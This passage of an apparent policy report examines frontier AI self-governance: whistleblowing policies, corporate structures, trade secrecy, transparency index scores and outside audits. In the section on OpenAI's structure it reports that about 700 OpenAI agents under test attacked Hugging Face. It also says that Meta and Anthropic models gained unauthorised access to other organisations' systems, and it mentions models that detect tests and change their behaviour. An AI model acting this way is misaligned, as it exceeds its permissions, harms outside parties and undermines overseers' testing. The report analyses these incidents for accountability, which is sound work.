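*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a 2023 interview study by Ali and colleagues, describes three obstacles to ethics work in companies. Product launches took priority over ethical concerns. Companies set numerical goals, but the benefits of ethics work are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships ethics staff relied on. As a result, people took a personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

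Both studies are dated, and they covered technology companies in general rather than today's frontier developers. Their small interview samples also can't show how common a problem is. But *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, the 2025 study of product managers, supports the finding about incentives, since it also found performance targets that rewarded other things. The finding about reorganisations fits what happened at OpenAI, which dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and its Preparedness team in 2026.

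Under the safety frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic, a tester who finds that a model could help make a biological weapon can now point to a written threshold and an identified decision-maker, rather than rely only on persuasion. Staff worried about harms the frameworks don't cover, such as a chatbot's effect on lonely users, probably still have to rely on persuasion alone.

Speaking up may still be risky. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, according to the Future of Life Institute. The company gave sexual discrimination as the reason. The timing doesn't prove that she was dismissed for her opposition, but colleagues with similar doubts may have become more cautious.

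### How warnings reach outsiders

An employee who cannot stop a release from inside may warn a regulator or a journalist. Katyal argues that protecting whistleblowers can counterbalance trade secrecy. Katyal's examples include Christopher Wylie, who risked a lawsuit for breaking nondisclosure agreements when he revealed that Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from Facebook. His disclosures led to federal inquiries.

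The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and none of the other five companies scored above 1.0. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies, while Google's score is based on answers it gave the institute. All nine companies scored zero for monitoring retaliation after an investigation ends, for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work and for independent certification. A zero can mean that the assessors found no information.

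In the institute's survey, three companies reported that their whistleblowing staff can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. Outsiders cannot check this. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, and similar figures from AI developers would at least show whether employees use the whistleblowing channels and what happens when they do.

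A company's rules on who receives complaints can also leave a gap. Anthropic promises that at least one board member will receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Its policy contains no such promise for complaints about the chief executive, who approves releases jointly with that officer. The institute scored companies on whether they have a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, and gave Anthropic zero and OpenAI and Google full marks.

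A company can also discourage warnings through non-disparagement agreements, in which people promise not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' shares in 2024 and has since told the institute that it has no such agreements, except in specific cases where the company and the employee have agreed not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses may still restrict some public statements, but not internal reports or reports to regulators. The exception for mutual agreements is worth asking about because a company could offer one to the employee whose criticism it fears most. Anthropic has gone further, promising that no non-disparagement clause will stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

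Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. At Meta's request, an arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. She did not work on frontier models, but her case shows Meta's AI staff what public criticism could cost them. Meta also scored zero on whether it states that such agreements cannot block safety warnings.

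The law now protects some employees who raise warnings. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they tell the authorities that a developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Illinois has passed similar protections, which take effect in January 2027. These laws do not protect an engineer who tells a newspaper about a chatbot's everyday harms.

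### Whether a special corporate form protects safety

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside their shareholders' interests. A trust at Anthropic and a foundation at OpenAI choose some or all of each company's directors. In theory, these arrangements let directors put safety ahead of profit.

The best-known test came under OpenAI's earlier structure. On 17 November 2023, its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

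An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the decision. The episode therefore can't show what would happen if directors blocked a dangerous model, but it does show that a legal power may have little effect when the company depends on people who oppose its use. Directors who tried to stop a valuable release might face the same opposition from employees and investors.

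The 2025 restructuring left the foundation with 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. In safety decisions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. However, most of them also sit on the foundation's board, so they largely supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote in them.

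The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested this structure. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests on 27 June, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its tests of hacking ability three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

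Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warnings. Its power to halt releases would not have helped, because the model was still being tested and staff below board level decided to continue. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have insisted on hearing about such incidents. OpenAI later had the committee oversee the investigation.

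An ordinary company might well have made the same mistake. Models from Meta, which has no special corporate form, and from Anthropic have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers those incidents less serious. The two delays Kolter described are better evidence that OpenAI's structure works, although a safety committee at an ordinary company could have requested them too. Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary company, received the same overall grade as OpenAI in the AI Safety Index.

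Anthropic's trust has not faced a comparable public test. The Pentagon dispute was between the company and the government, not between the trust and the company's managers. On paper, the trust elects four of the seven directors. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out in October that one of those four seats was vacant and that the chief executive could break ties, so the trust's three directors could have lost a vote to the other three.

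Anthropic's share listing in November gave the founders more control. Anthropic explained in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that a single share held by a founder-owned company would carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Before that, Fortune (2026) had reported a paper's argument that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust agreement is not public.

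This arrangement protects Anthropic's managers from investors who want faster releases. It offers much less protection if the founders misjudge a danger, because they have more votes than the other shareholders combined and one of them makes the release decision. Its effect on safety therefore depends heavily on the founders' convictions, which it helps preserve.

A company can also give up a special legal form without the public noticing. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was still describing itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2025, before news emerged that it had dropped that status. Anyone relying on a company's legal form should check its current charter.

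## Testing a company's reasons for secrecy

Companies that refuse to publish a test result or explain an incident often say that the information is commercially sensitive or would be dangerous if misused. This is sometimes true, so outsiders who reject every refusal will end up demanding things that no sensible company would publish. But accepting every refusal would leave them knowing only what the company wants people to know.

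### What trade secret law protects

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Whether something qualifies depends on the facts of each case (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). A list of the best sources of training data might qualify if the company restricts who can see it. A failed safety test is less likely to qualify if rivals could not use the result and the company mainly wants to hide it from customers.

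Trade secret law lets the owner of a secret sue people who steal or leak it. It does not stop a rival from working out the same thing independently, or forbid the owner to share the secret. So a company that cites trade secrecy when it refuses to answer a question is usually choosing not to answer.

Courts have sometimes accepted such secrecy even when someone's freedom was at stake. Rost discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, although the court could not check the company's method. The court required written warnings and said the score must not decide the sentence. Katyal writes that courts often refuse to let defendants see the source code of software that produced evidence against them.

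Rost thinks disclosure would largely solve the problem with COMPAS, because anyone with statistical training could assess the method. Disclosure would help less with frontier models, which can detect tests and change their behaviour, and which nobody fully understands even with access to their weights and training logs. But much of what outsiders want to know about self-governance is simpler information that disclosure would provide, such as whether a company ran a test and how long the testers had.

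### What AI developers withhold

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the best overview of what developers keep private. For its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked what 13 companies had disclosed about their flagship models.

Companies were most secretive about training data. Eight disclosed nothing about the size or make-up of their data and gave outsiders no way to inspect or reproduce it. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licensed. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, said how much computing power they had used to train their models.

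Companies were more open about test results than about how they ran the tests. Twelve of the 13 published results on what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Only four published risk test results when they released their models. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its model. The average score for monitoring after release, which includes reporting security incidents and misuse, was 43%.

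The Index covers released models, and none of its indicators is about how a company uses unreleased ones in its own research. A company could get full marks without disclosing anything about that use.

Wan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the secrecy. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and disclosing risks could help injured customers sue. Companies may also see their computing infrastructure as an advantage over competitors. Only this last reason is about protecting something a rival could use. Wanting to avoid lawsuits is understandable, but trade secret law is not meant to hide evidence from people a company may have harmed.

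### How to test a refusal

An outsider can start by asking who would use the information and what they would do with it. If it would save a rival months of research, the company has a good reason to withhold the details, though perhaps not to withhold a summary. If it would help someone steal a model or build a weapon, the reason is even stronger. If it would only embarrass the company or expose it to criticism, the company should publish it.

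The outsider should then ask whether a reviewer could see the material in confidence. Most objections to publishing a document don't apply to showing it to one qualified person who has agreed to keep it private. A company that also refuses confidential review needs a separate reason, such as that the reviewer works for a competitor or can't store the material safely.

Another test is whether a competitor has already published the same kind of information. If one has, the company should be able to explain why its situation is different. The table applies these tests to the main things developers withhold.

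| Information | Would it help a rival? | Would it help an attacker? | A reasonable request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, if it gives exact sources and proportions; broad categories help much less | Usually not much | Publish the categories, and show a reviewer what dangerous material the company removed |
| Computing power | Somewhat, because it shows how efficient the company is | Hardly | Publish the total for each released model, and give regulators or investors the safety team's share |
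| Test details | Dates and methods help little; specially written questions may help more | Yes, if they include successful attacks | Publish dates, methods and results, and show the attacks to vetted experts |
| Incidents | Rarely | Yes, until the company fixes the flaw | Tell the authorities at once, and publish an account after the repair |
| Internal use of models | Yes, if it reveals research plans | Sometimes, if it reveals gaps in monitoring | Publish the safeguards and any serious failures, and show a reviewer the records |

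### Two examples

Suppose testers find 12 prompts that get past a model's safeguards and produce useful instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Publishing the prompts would give attackers a way past those safeguards, and the same prompts might work on other companies' models. Publishing them would also embarrass the company, but that doesn't weaken its case for keeping them private.

A vetted biology expert could still read the prompts and answers on the company's premises, confirm how dangerous the answers were, and test whether the prompts still worked after the company said it had fixed the problem. The public could learn how many attempts the testers made, how many succeeded and whether the fix worked. The company would then have to account for the failure without publishing the dangerous details.

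A model may do well on test questions that were in its training data without being able to answer new ones. Suppose a company reports that its model got 160 of 200 questions right, or 80%. If 100 of the questions were in the training data and the model got 95 of those right, it got only 65 of the 100 new questions right. A customer who relied on the published 80% would overestimate how well the model answers new questions.

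Publishing the amount of overlap and both scores would not tell a rival where the company got its data, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use them. They might make the company's model look worse, but customers need that information. Measuring the overlap takes some work, and a company that hasn't done it should say so instead of calling the figure confidential. None of the 13 companies disclosed the overlap adequately.

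### Scores from 2023 to 2025

The Transparency Index awards one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into a model, such as data, computing power and labour; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 cover its use, including monitoring and whistleblower protections. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time.

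| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Evidence | Public information that the researchers found | Reports from all 14 companies | Reports from seven companies, and public information on the other six |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted and 9 unchanged |

The average score in 2025 was 40.69. Companies scored lowest on the properties of training data (15%), usage (25%), computing power (26%) and the model's effects after release (29%). They were much more open about safeguards for customers building on their models (75%) and about acceptable use rules (69%), which they have to publish anyway for customers to follow them.

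The rise in 2024 partly reflects a change of method, because companies could earn points by including new information in their reports to the researchers. They did this for 16.6 indicators on average. This was a real gain in disclosure, but the researchers had asked companies directly, so it doesn't show that companies had become more open without being asked.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers made many indicators stricter and fewer companies cooperated. For instance, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now had to list the ones it had specifically trained for. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%.

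The list of companies also changed. The four new companies in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the nine from the previous edition averaged 49. The newcomers account for about half of the fall from 58 to 41. The rest comes from stricter indicators, the departure of other companies and real reductions in disclosure, but we can't tell from the averages how much each contributed. Some companies certainly disclosed less. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

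A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into responding. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores in 2025, the replies raised the final scores by an average of 9.7 points. The Index is therefore a fair measure of how willing a company is to answer detailed questions. It is a poor measure of safety, because publishing a model's water use earns as many points as publishing its risk test results, and a company can earn points by disclosing bad practices.

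### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary covers 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether and why the developer cleaned them. The law applies to systems released since 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems.

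xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. Its complaint described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company made three arguments:

- Trade secrets are property, so forcing a company to publish them takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.
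- The law forces the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.
- The law is too vague for a company to know how much it must disclose.

California replied that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and understand their likely biases. It also said xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal.

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its arguments. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) that he did not rule that the law was constitutional.

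xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force, and the district court has paused its own proceedings until the appeal ends.

A broad ruling for xAI could threaten the safety-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois, not just California's training-data law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the result may depend on how strictly the judges apply the First Amendment. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Judge Bernal applied a less demanding intermediate test. California wants the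 most lenient one, which courts often use for factual statements about products. One lawyer supporting California told Transformer that he expected the state to win.

xAI's property argument depends on how much detail the law requires. Its demand would be reasonable if it concerned a list of every dataset and its share of the total, because a rival could copy the recipe. But Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have published general summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts these, xAI will have to explain why a similar summary would cost it more. xAI has itself posted a summary that names broad groups of sources. The company has a better argument about older models, since it built some of them before the law existed and could reasonably have expected to keep their data secret.

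Summaries this general protect trade secrets but don't tell readers much. OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and AI-generated data. An illustrator could not use it to find out whether a particular drawing was included, and a safety researcher could not tell whether the company had removed material that might help someone make a biological weapon. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group that supports California in the case, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing such data is probably the best safeguard against this kind of misuse. A reviewer with confidential access could check the filtering without revealing the company's sources, which would be more useful than a slightly longer public summary.

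### Who checks what a company blacks out

A company can redact sensitive parts of a document instead of keeping the whole document secret. California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. Sokhansanj notes that the state also leaves trade secrets out of its own public reports. This exclusion protects the law against lawsuits like xAI's, but may make the reports less informative.

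Anthropic's policy relies more on people inside the company. The company decides what to remove from each public Risk Report, and the main check is that at least 200 employees can read the full version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review.

SB 53 is better at preserving evidence, because an investigator could demand the full document years later. Under Anthropic's approach, employees who know the subject read the full report, so they are more likely to catch an unjustified redaction quickly. But they work for the company that made the redactions and may hesitate to complain. Neither set of rules requires anyone independent to approve a redaction before publication, so a developer could redact an embarrassing result as a trade secret and face no questions unless someone already suspected a problem.

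METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how an outside reviewer can inform the public while a company keeps most of the relevant data private. Because METR saw private data, it could tell the public about its doubts over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the automated-research threshold.

A reviewer can discourage abuse without checking every redaction. Suppose a report has 40 redactions, and eight of them hide information that should be public. A reviewer who picks ten at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one of the eight. This check would greatly raise the chance of catching a company that hides a skipped test, as long as the reviewer chooses the sample and can publish the result. Because one redaction can matter more than the other 39 combined, the reviewer should also say whether the hidden material would change a reader's view of the risk.

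### The case for secrecy

Companies have less reason to invest in something that competitors can copy for free. xAI told the court that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Suppose a company can spend $50 million on finding better data and expects to earn an extra $80 million from it. If publishing its sources let rivals copy them and cut those earnings to $30 million, the company would lose $20 million, so it would do better not to search. Even a partial list could help rivals, as xAI argues, because knowing where to look reduces their search costs.

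This argument applies to methods for building better models, but it is much weaker for safety tests, because the public benefits when rivals copy a good one. A company might have less incentive to invent a test that others can use for free, but a government or industry body could pay for that work.

Secrecy can also prevent harm. A detailed description of a company's defences would help thieves, and some test results would help people who want to build weapons. Publishing what an unreleased model can do could make competition more dangerous, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

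These are reasons to be careful about detail, and companies often manage to disclose information carefully. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had disclosed how they protect their model weights. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both cite security when they withhold other information. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at this level of detail reduces security little, if at all.

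Sometimes a company doesn't have the information or isn't free to share it. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they use, or its contract with the cloud provider may forbid it to disclose this. The Index usually gives a company the point if it explains this clearly and names the party that has the information. Any outsider could follow the same rule, because they would then know whom to ask next.

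### Companies that disclose more

If disclosing a lot ruined a company's business, the companies that did it should be rare and struggling. The three highest scores in the 2025 Index went to IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which all sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers may want evidence about a model's risks before they build on it, and IBM uses trustworthiness as a selling point. Yet one company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for developers that focus on business customers.

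IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the final training run and later training. But the model is small and IBM has many other sources of income, so its openness is weak evidence that a company spending far more on a frontier model could publish the same figures without helping its rivals. Amazon, like IBM, sells its models mainly to businesses, but it scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness.

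Anthropic and OpenAI make a better comparison, since they compete directly at the frontier. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, and Anthropic satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did except two, on its bug bounty and on how it deletes user data. Anthropic's revenue still grew fast in 2026, so disclosing more than its rival didn't ruin it. Its products may have succeeded for other reasons, and it might have grown faster by disclosing less.

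A company can publish a model's weights without being transparent about how it made the model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released the weights of the flagship models that the Index scored, but the three companies averaged only 30. Outsiders could download and study these models but couldn't tell from the companies' documents how well the companies had tested them for risks before release.

The scores also help show how far trade secrecy explains the differences between companies. Wan and colleagues conclude that the range, from 14 to 95, mainly reflects how much each company values transparency. That is convincing for the extremes, because the law didn't force xAI to score 14 or prevent IBM from scoring 95. It is less convincing for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all scored between 31 and 46. Anthropic and OpenAI matched on 85 of the 100 indicators. Companies that compete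 for the same customers and face similar lawsuits seem to reach similar decisions about what to hide. If a frontier developer published what its flagship model cost and kept its customers, that would be much stronger evidence that openness is commercially viable, but only IBM and Writer disclosed that figure in 2025.

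## Judging outside reviewers: access, independence and power

A reviewer with confidential access can tell the public whether a company's claims are true without giving away its secrets. But when a company reports that outside experts tested its model, they may have sent questions to a chatbot for three days or spent months reading internal files. Five questions help to tell good reviews from bad ones:

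1. What could the reviewer see?
2. How long did they have?
3. Who chose them, and who paid them?
4. Could they publish their findings without the company's approval?
5. What followed from a bad finding, or would have followed?

A weakness in access, independence or power can by itself make a review worthless to outsiders. For example, a reviewer might have full access for six months and find a serious problem, but if the contract forbids publication and the company can ignore the result, the public is no safer or better informed.

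### Testing a model and auditing a company

Suppose testers spend three weeks attacking a new chatbot and find that it reliably refuses to help with weapons. They may be right about the chatbot and still give a misleading picture of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than 20 organisations, describes four ways this can happen.

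The company may have riskier models that the testers never saw, such as a research version with fewer restrictions. It may change the chatbot after the test by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool. Parts that are safe on their own may become dangerous when combined. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request but carry it out once an agent has split it into innocent-looking steps. The company may also guard its public service well but its model weights badly, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards.

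An audit of the company would cover these gaps. Auditors would examine its models, its security, how it makes decisions and how it uses its computing power, which could reveal a training run it hadn't mentioned. No test of a released product would have revealed the warning signs that came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but an auditor reading incident logs and interviewing staff might have found them.

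### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which describe how sure an auditor can be of a conclusion. A high level doesn't mean a company is safe, since an auditor could be very sure that its safeguards are terrible. The table lists the levels with the group's January 2026 estimates of when each would be feasible and what it would cost. The group calls the cost figures very uncertain.

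| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; part of a model's inner workings, safety documents, computing records, interviews across the company | Sloppy work, cherry-picked results, rules that staff ignore | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; hidden training runs | By mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
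| 3, high | Several years; everything, including model weights | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; also checks on chips and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

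They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At both levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A typical level 1 audit would conclude that the auditors had found no evidence in three weeks that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion is useful, but it doesn't show that the company is safe. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with the public's expectation that an audit will rule out fraud, and AI auditors will probably have the same trouble unless they state the level in every report.

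### Who tests frontier models now

Most outside reviewers test models rather than audit companies. The table applies the five questions to private evaluators and to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It draws mainly on the survey by Brundage and colleagues, which describes practice at the end of 2025.

| | Private evaluators, such as METR | UK and US government institutes |
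|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Usually only a model's answers; METR has also seen unredacted reports and private company data | Unreleased models, in some cases with their written reasoning and internal documents |
| How long they have | Rarely more than a few weeks, sometimes days | Usually short; the US framework of 2026 allows up to 30 days before a release |
| Who chooses and pays | Developers choose; philanthropists and developers generally pay | Governments pay; developers decide whether to take part |
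| Whether they can publish | Depends on the contract | The UK institute publishes more than most, but public reports are uncommon |
| What follows a bad finding | The developer decides | The developer decides, unless the government uses other powers |

Short testing windows seriously limit outside reviewers, who lose part of that time to software faults, strict limits on how many questions they can send, and developers who change the model halfway through. Developers also often refuse to promise not to train on the test questions, and training on them could make them useless for later tests.

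Companies should at least name their outside testers, so that readers can ask them what they saw and whether they agree with the company's summary. Some system cards mention testers without naming them, and Google DeepMind's often do.

METR's work with Anthropic is about the best available example of private review. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage among the first level 1 audits, though METR staff are among their co-authors. METR read an unredacted version of a safety document and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. It also published its doubts about the August 2026 Risk Report, though Anthropic might have preferred that it didn't.

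A private evaluator can have good access and still disagree with a company in public, as METR did with Anthropic. But METR could not make Anthropic act on its doubts, and it needs the company's goodwill to see the next report. An evaluator in that position may soften a criticism without being asked. That one published disagreement is evidence that METR resists this pressure, but it doesn't show how often other evaluators give in.

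Reviewers who use only the public version of a product don't need a developer's invitation, and they sign no contract with the developer that controls what they publish. But they see only what a customer sees, and a company may suspend their accounts if their tests look like misuse. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to suspend researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly, a promise many software companies already make to security researchers.

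### Testing by governments

Government testers don't need a developer's money, and they may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that a private evaluator doesn't. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has between 21 and 50 employees. CAISI has substantially fewer resources than the UK institute.

A government tester such as CAISI is independent of the companies, but its leaders and aims can change with politics. CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the current administration's priorities. Its director, Chris Fall, replaced a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days.

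In 2026 the US government set out to make this testing more systematic. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025, but on 2 June 2026 he signed a new one calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it.

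Based on the order, the framework should cover how the government protects models it receives up to 30 days before release and which "trusted partners" also get early access, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The framework is unclassified, but the threshold that decides which models qualify is classified, as is the process for measuring how well models can hack.

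Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. A developer that wasn't invited would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

There is a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and attackers could learn from them. It is harder to see how anyone could misuse a description of who reviews a model, how long they have and what happens to the results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the White House's decision not to release its evaluation framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

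The order also rules out using the framework as a licensing system, so a developer can decline a review or release a model after a bad one. But the government has powers that private evaluators lack. In June, its export controls took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, and it worked with the company on stronger security before they returned.

Published criteria matter more for this kind of power than for advice. Without them, outsiders can't check whether the government treats a company it dislikes the same way as one it favours. A court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, but that ruling doesn't show that the export controls were retaliation too.

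### The White House accord and the Illinois law

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

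The accord originally had no dates, but the companies and the administration agreed to some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | Deadline | Not specified in the reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
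| Internal team | 31 December 2026 | Its size, budget and authority |
| Outside auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | What the auditor can see, who counts as independent, whether the findings become public, and when the work must end |
| Board committee | Companies will "aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether it can stop a release |

Oddly, each company has to hire an auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to check. Those standards are also "internal", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could therefore choose undemanding standards, pay an auditor to confirm that it meets them, and still comply with the accord.

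The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Laws or regulations may eventually follow, according to the text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

The accord still goes further than the White House commitments of 2023, which asked for outside testing but not for an auditor to check the company's own controls. The auditor's findings also go to the board committee, which has to ensure that the company fixes any problems. And the accord covers Meta and xAI, which had been much less consistent about outside testing than Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Brundage and colleagues.

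Its value will depend on contracts that the companies are signing now. From January, an investor or journalist can ask each of the six companies for the auditor's name, the fee, the list of systems the auditor may examine and the clause on publication. Disclosing these would not help a rival or an attacker much.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, will make outside audits a legal duty. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, at least a year after the accord's auditors begin work, but a developer that skips one will be breaking the law and not just a promise.

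A yearly audit is frequent enough for a company's decision-making and security, which change slowly, but not for its models, which change every few weeks. By the time an auditor's report is ready, customers may be using a different model. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding a review for each major release or serious incident, and automated checks that detect when a product no longer matches the version the auditors examined.

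### When auditors depend on the companies they audit

Requiring audits by law doesn't guarantee that they're honest. The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose the right to audit. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and plants could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements.

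Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's regulator over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
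- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
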